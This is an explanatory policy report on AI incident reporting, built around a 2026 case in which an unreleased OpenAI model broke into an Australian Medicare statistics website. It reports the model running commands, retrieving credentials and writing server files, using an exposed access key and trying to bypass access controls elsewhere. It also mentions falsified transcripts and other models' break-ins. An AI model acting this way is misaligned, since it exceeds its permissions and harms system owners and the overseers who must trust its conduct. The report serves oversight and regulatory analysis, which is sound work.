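An investigator can test from outside whether an AI travel agent favours hotels that pay its developer. Most of what a regulator wants to know is harder to find out, because the developer chooses the safety tests, keeps the logs and usually finds failures first. If a developer reports that its monitoring works, the regulator has to check the claim to be assured of it, but it can check only what the law or the developer lets it see.

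### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement. OpenAI said the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had read anybody's medical records.

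The model was still looking for the statistics, so this was an overeager action. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises those messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaks into the website (early on 19 June in eastern Australia) |
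| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the breach does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check |
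| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the website offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays Guardian Australia's report of the meeting on 1 September. The report doesn't show that Altman knew about the breach at the time.

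Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Services Australia needed to know about the flaw in its server to close it, but didn't need a full explanation of the model's behaviour.

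OpenAI's email also said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In the meantime, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the email's claim. The mistake matters because stolen credentials can let someone back in after the original flaw is fixed.

The government's first public account had a similar problem. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and had tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

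Early reports will often contain such errors, so a developer should mark them as provisional and correct them quickly. The recipient also needs its own evidence. Services Australia searched its logs to see whether the model had done anything that OpenAI's email left out. It could do this because the model had acted on Services Australia's server, but it had no comparable way to check what had happened inside OpenAI. Kwon agreed at the hearing that without the email, the breach might have gone undiscovered.

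### What the delay did to the relationship

Albanese described the direct effects of the breach as minor but said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. His government, which had been trying to persuade AI companies to train models in Australia, set up a task force to investigate OpenAI.

The emails show that officials knew little about what OpenAI would do next. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was publishing reports of other incidents on a schedule of six or 12 business days, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. Services Australia's head of information security replied that he would contact OpenAI. Although the government wanted OpenAI to disclose the breach to it promptly, he later wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything about the breach public without mutual consent.

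OpenAI apologised in a blog post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, the company also offered money and technical help for Australia's cyber defences, and promised a task force with independent Australian experts to improve how it notifies the government. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

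By November, the government had decided not to rely on such promises. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to report incidents rapidly or refused independent checks of their models. The government still wanted to work with the companies, and Marles argued that Australia had to engage with them to influence how the technology develops.

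The government announced plans for national AI standards in July, before it knew about the breach, so the breach did not start the move towards regulation. The delay probably had more influence on what the standards would say about notification. The effect on public opinion is unknown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of Australians considered AI a risk and 17% an opportunity, but the survey took place in August, before the public had heard of the breach.

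Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That promise is hard to assess, because a company can report an incident soon after discovering it but take months to discover it, as Anthropic did with break-ins by its own models.

### Where the 83 days went

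OpenAI sent its email about 83 days after the breach. It apparently had not identified the breach for roughly the first 54 days, but its security team had a record of it for at least the last 29.

A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have shortened only the last 29 days. The email would have arrived after about 69 days with a 15-day limit, and after about 57 with a three-day limit. The first 54 days, before OpenAI discovered the incident, depended on its monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

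The government then took five days to close the website and nine to inform the prime minister's office. A direct government contact available around the clock would have helped more than stricter reporting rules for OpenAI, and any government that requires urgent reports needs one.

### Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to record events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or sooner in the worst cases. The Act allows them to submit an incomplete report first and a full one later, which is the approach Kwon said OpenAI had learned to take.

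None of these duties applied in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that repairs a retailer's sales report would not normally count as high-risk even after those dates.

A separate part of the Act, which already applies, covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from them and test their models itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose these fines for incomplete or misleading information, which gives developers a reason to check what they submit.

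California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| Law | What outsiders receive | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
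|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Incident reports, and documents or model access on demand | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and incident reports | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

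These laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risks, and the breach caused none of these. The EU's Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's model was unreleased. A report to California or Brussels also might not have reached Services Australia. To catch such cases, laws would need to cover internal testing and require developers to notify the organisation whose system the agent entered.

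The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 and promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or ignored, but a regulator would benefit only if it also received the findings.

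### What Australia and Britain plan to add

As of December, Australia planned to go further than these laws. A government review of the Medicare breach made 18 recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government separately promised to make reporting mandatory and plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

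Australia is also considering a duty to keep safety controls in place at every stage of a model's development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The duty would cover the stage at which the Medicare breach happened.

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testing bodies, but no law gives it access to models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will disclose incidents or give access to models before release. It also doesn't settle what happens when the institute considers a model unsafe and the developer disagrees. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves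 whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent verification of safety claims and stop dangerous training or testing. It also wants developers to report near misses. A near miss can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt, but outsiders are especially unlikely to notice one.

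Australia plans a similar division, in which its AI Safety Institute would test models and the new regulator would impose penalties. Engineers may speak more openly to a technical evaluator who cannot fine their employer. That advantage shrinks if the evaluator has to pass everything to the regulator.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's company and can look at the raw records, while a regulator that receives only finished reports sees what the developer chose to write down. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee proposed embedded evaluators in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee's final report envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities.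 Developers that train their models outside Australia might meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes.

An embedded evaluator with the right access could have seen OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, four weeks before Services Australia received the email. But if the evaluator's contract required OpenAI's permission to tell anyone, the company could still have waited until it understood more of the facts before informing Australia.

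Two large developers have promised a similar arrangement. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A voluntary arrangement can start sooner than a law, but the developer can usually choose the evaluator and limit or end its access.

Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They found falsified transcripts that no public statement would have revealed, but they did not check OpenAI's own report. An investigator with legal powers could have stayed longer and chosen which claims to test. Aviation authorities have such powers after a crash, but no equivalent body yet investigates AI incidents.

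Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may come to share the engineers' assumptions or hope for a job there. They will also see trade secrets and customers' conversations, and each evaluator is another person who could leak them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help keep them independent, but it would expose each company's confidential information to more people.

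There may not be enough qualified people either. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them and how it would know they were capable.

### Auditors and their clients

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to upset the developer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

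The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. The repeat measurements may have been essential. A second inspector can take a new reading from the same chimney, but there is no agreed measure of how safely an agent behaves. AI auditors could come closer to this kind of repeat check by keeping the version of the agent they tested, the test and all the records, so that another team could repeat a sample of their work.

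A regulator could copy the central fund fairly easily, since it would need to collect fees from only a few large developers. Their small number is also a problem, because several can depend on one contractor, as they did on Irregular. Assigning auditors at random would not help much if every available auditor used the same flawed test.

### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

A developer that discovers an incident nobody else knows about has to decide whether to report it. If it considered only its own costs, it would report when

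cost of reporting < chance that others find out × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in investigations and lost business, and the incident has a 5% chance of coming to light otherwise. Reporting would then save the developer money, on average, only if being caught cost more than $40 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $50,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the $40 million threshold would fall to $4 million.

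Companies also report for better reasons, and losing trust can hurt them far more than a fine. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach even though Services Australia might never have discovered it. But a reporting system should not depend on every developer doing the same, and heavier penalties for the incident itself can make developers more tempted to stay silent.

The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. This would give developers a stronger reason to invest in controls, but it could also lead their lawyers to advise engineers not to write down what went wrong.

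The parliamentary committee's answer is limited-use protection, which would stop regulators from using the information in a compulsory report to penalise the company that made it. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time are expected to get some protection, though the government had not settled the details.

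This protection works best when evidence exists outside the company. In the Medicare case, investigators could build a case from Services Australia's logs. If an agent caused harm entirely within OpenAI's systems, OpenAI would hold almost all the evidence, and a ban on using its report might in practice prevent any penalty. The protection should therefore cover the report but not the original logs, which the company should have to preserve. It should also lapse if the company knowingly leaves something out of the report.

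Aviation has the best-known system of protected reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

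People have submitted well over a million reports, which suggests that they trust the arrangement, and NASA has used the reports to warn airlines and airports about hazards. The reports are weaker evidence of how much safer the system has made flying, because many other things improved over the same period. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

Anonymity would be difficult to copy, because a report from one of half a dozen leading AI developers could easily identify the company, whereas a report from one of thousands of pilots reveals little about who wrote it. The model may suit the developers' employees better than the companies themselves. Former employees told the House of Commons committee about contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. A confidential channel to an independent body would let an engineer report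 a near miss without first persuading the company to do so.

### Secrecy and paperwork

Some information has to stay private for a time. The flaw in the Medicare website was open until 15 September, and announcing it publicly before then could have shown other attackers how to get in. Australia has also published the recommendations of its rapid review but not the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public therefore cannot check whether the findings support the recommendations.

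Even if a report is secret, the operator of the affected system should get the technical details immediately, and the regulator should get them along with evidence of what the developer knew and when. The public can wait for the details until someone has fixed the flaw, as long as there is a deadline for publishing them. Without a deadline, the developer and the government may both find reasons to delay, especially if both handled the incident badly.

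Thorough investigation is also expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for misaligned behaviour, using about 7,000 dedicated processors. A competitor that searched less carefully would save most of the money and have fewer incidents to report. A regulator that compares developers' reports should therefore also ask each company what share of its records it has examined and how.

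Reporting also takes staff time. According to geomastery's personal blog, *a harder target*, Australia's Department of Home Affairs acknowledged in a review that compliance reporting draws scarce cyber-security staff away from incident response. A short first report with a fixed list of questions would take less time. Services Australia mainly needed to know which system the agent had entered, how it got in, what it took and whether it could return.

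### What developers tell each other

Other developers can often use an incident report sooner than a regulator can. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look. Irregular's other clients had the same reason to check their tests once they knew about the flaw. If developers had to tell each other about faults in shared contractors and tools, they could start such reviews before the press reported anything.

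In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members decide what to share, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much they share. The agreement may help developers prevent incidents, but it gives regulators little assurance.

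Competition law sometimes makes it harder for developers to share information with each other. Companies that discuss prices or release plans risk breaking it, and their lawyers may also discourage contact that would be legal. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the FTC tried to reassure companies by stating that properly designed sharing of cyber security threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A warning that agents can escape through a particular download service fits that description of threat information well.

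An agreement to delay a model until everyone has fixed the problem is legally riskier, because it limits what competitors offer customers. Developers that want to agree on a delay would be safer with a government order or an exemption, which should be narrow because a safety agreement among the largest developers could also keep out smaller ones.

Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's models, run with some of the safeguards for ordinary customers relaxed. A rival has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them. In that exercise, both companies had agreed to take part, and each could expect the other to publish findings about the models it had tested.

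Comparisons commissioned by one of the companies being compared deserve more caution. When Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, the published results favoured Anthropic's models over OpenAI's. They may be accurate, but a company can commission several comparisons and publish only the flattering ones. Readers could trust such results more if the company announced each comparison before it began, promised to publish the results whatever they were, and gave the rival the failed cases in time to reproduce them.
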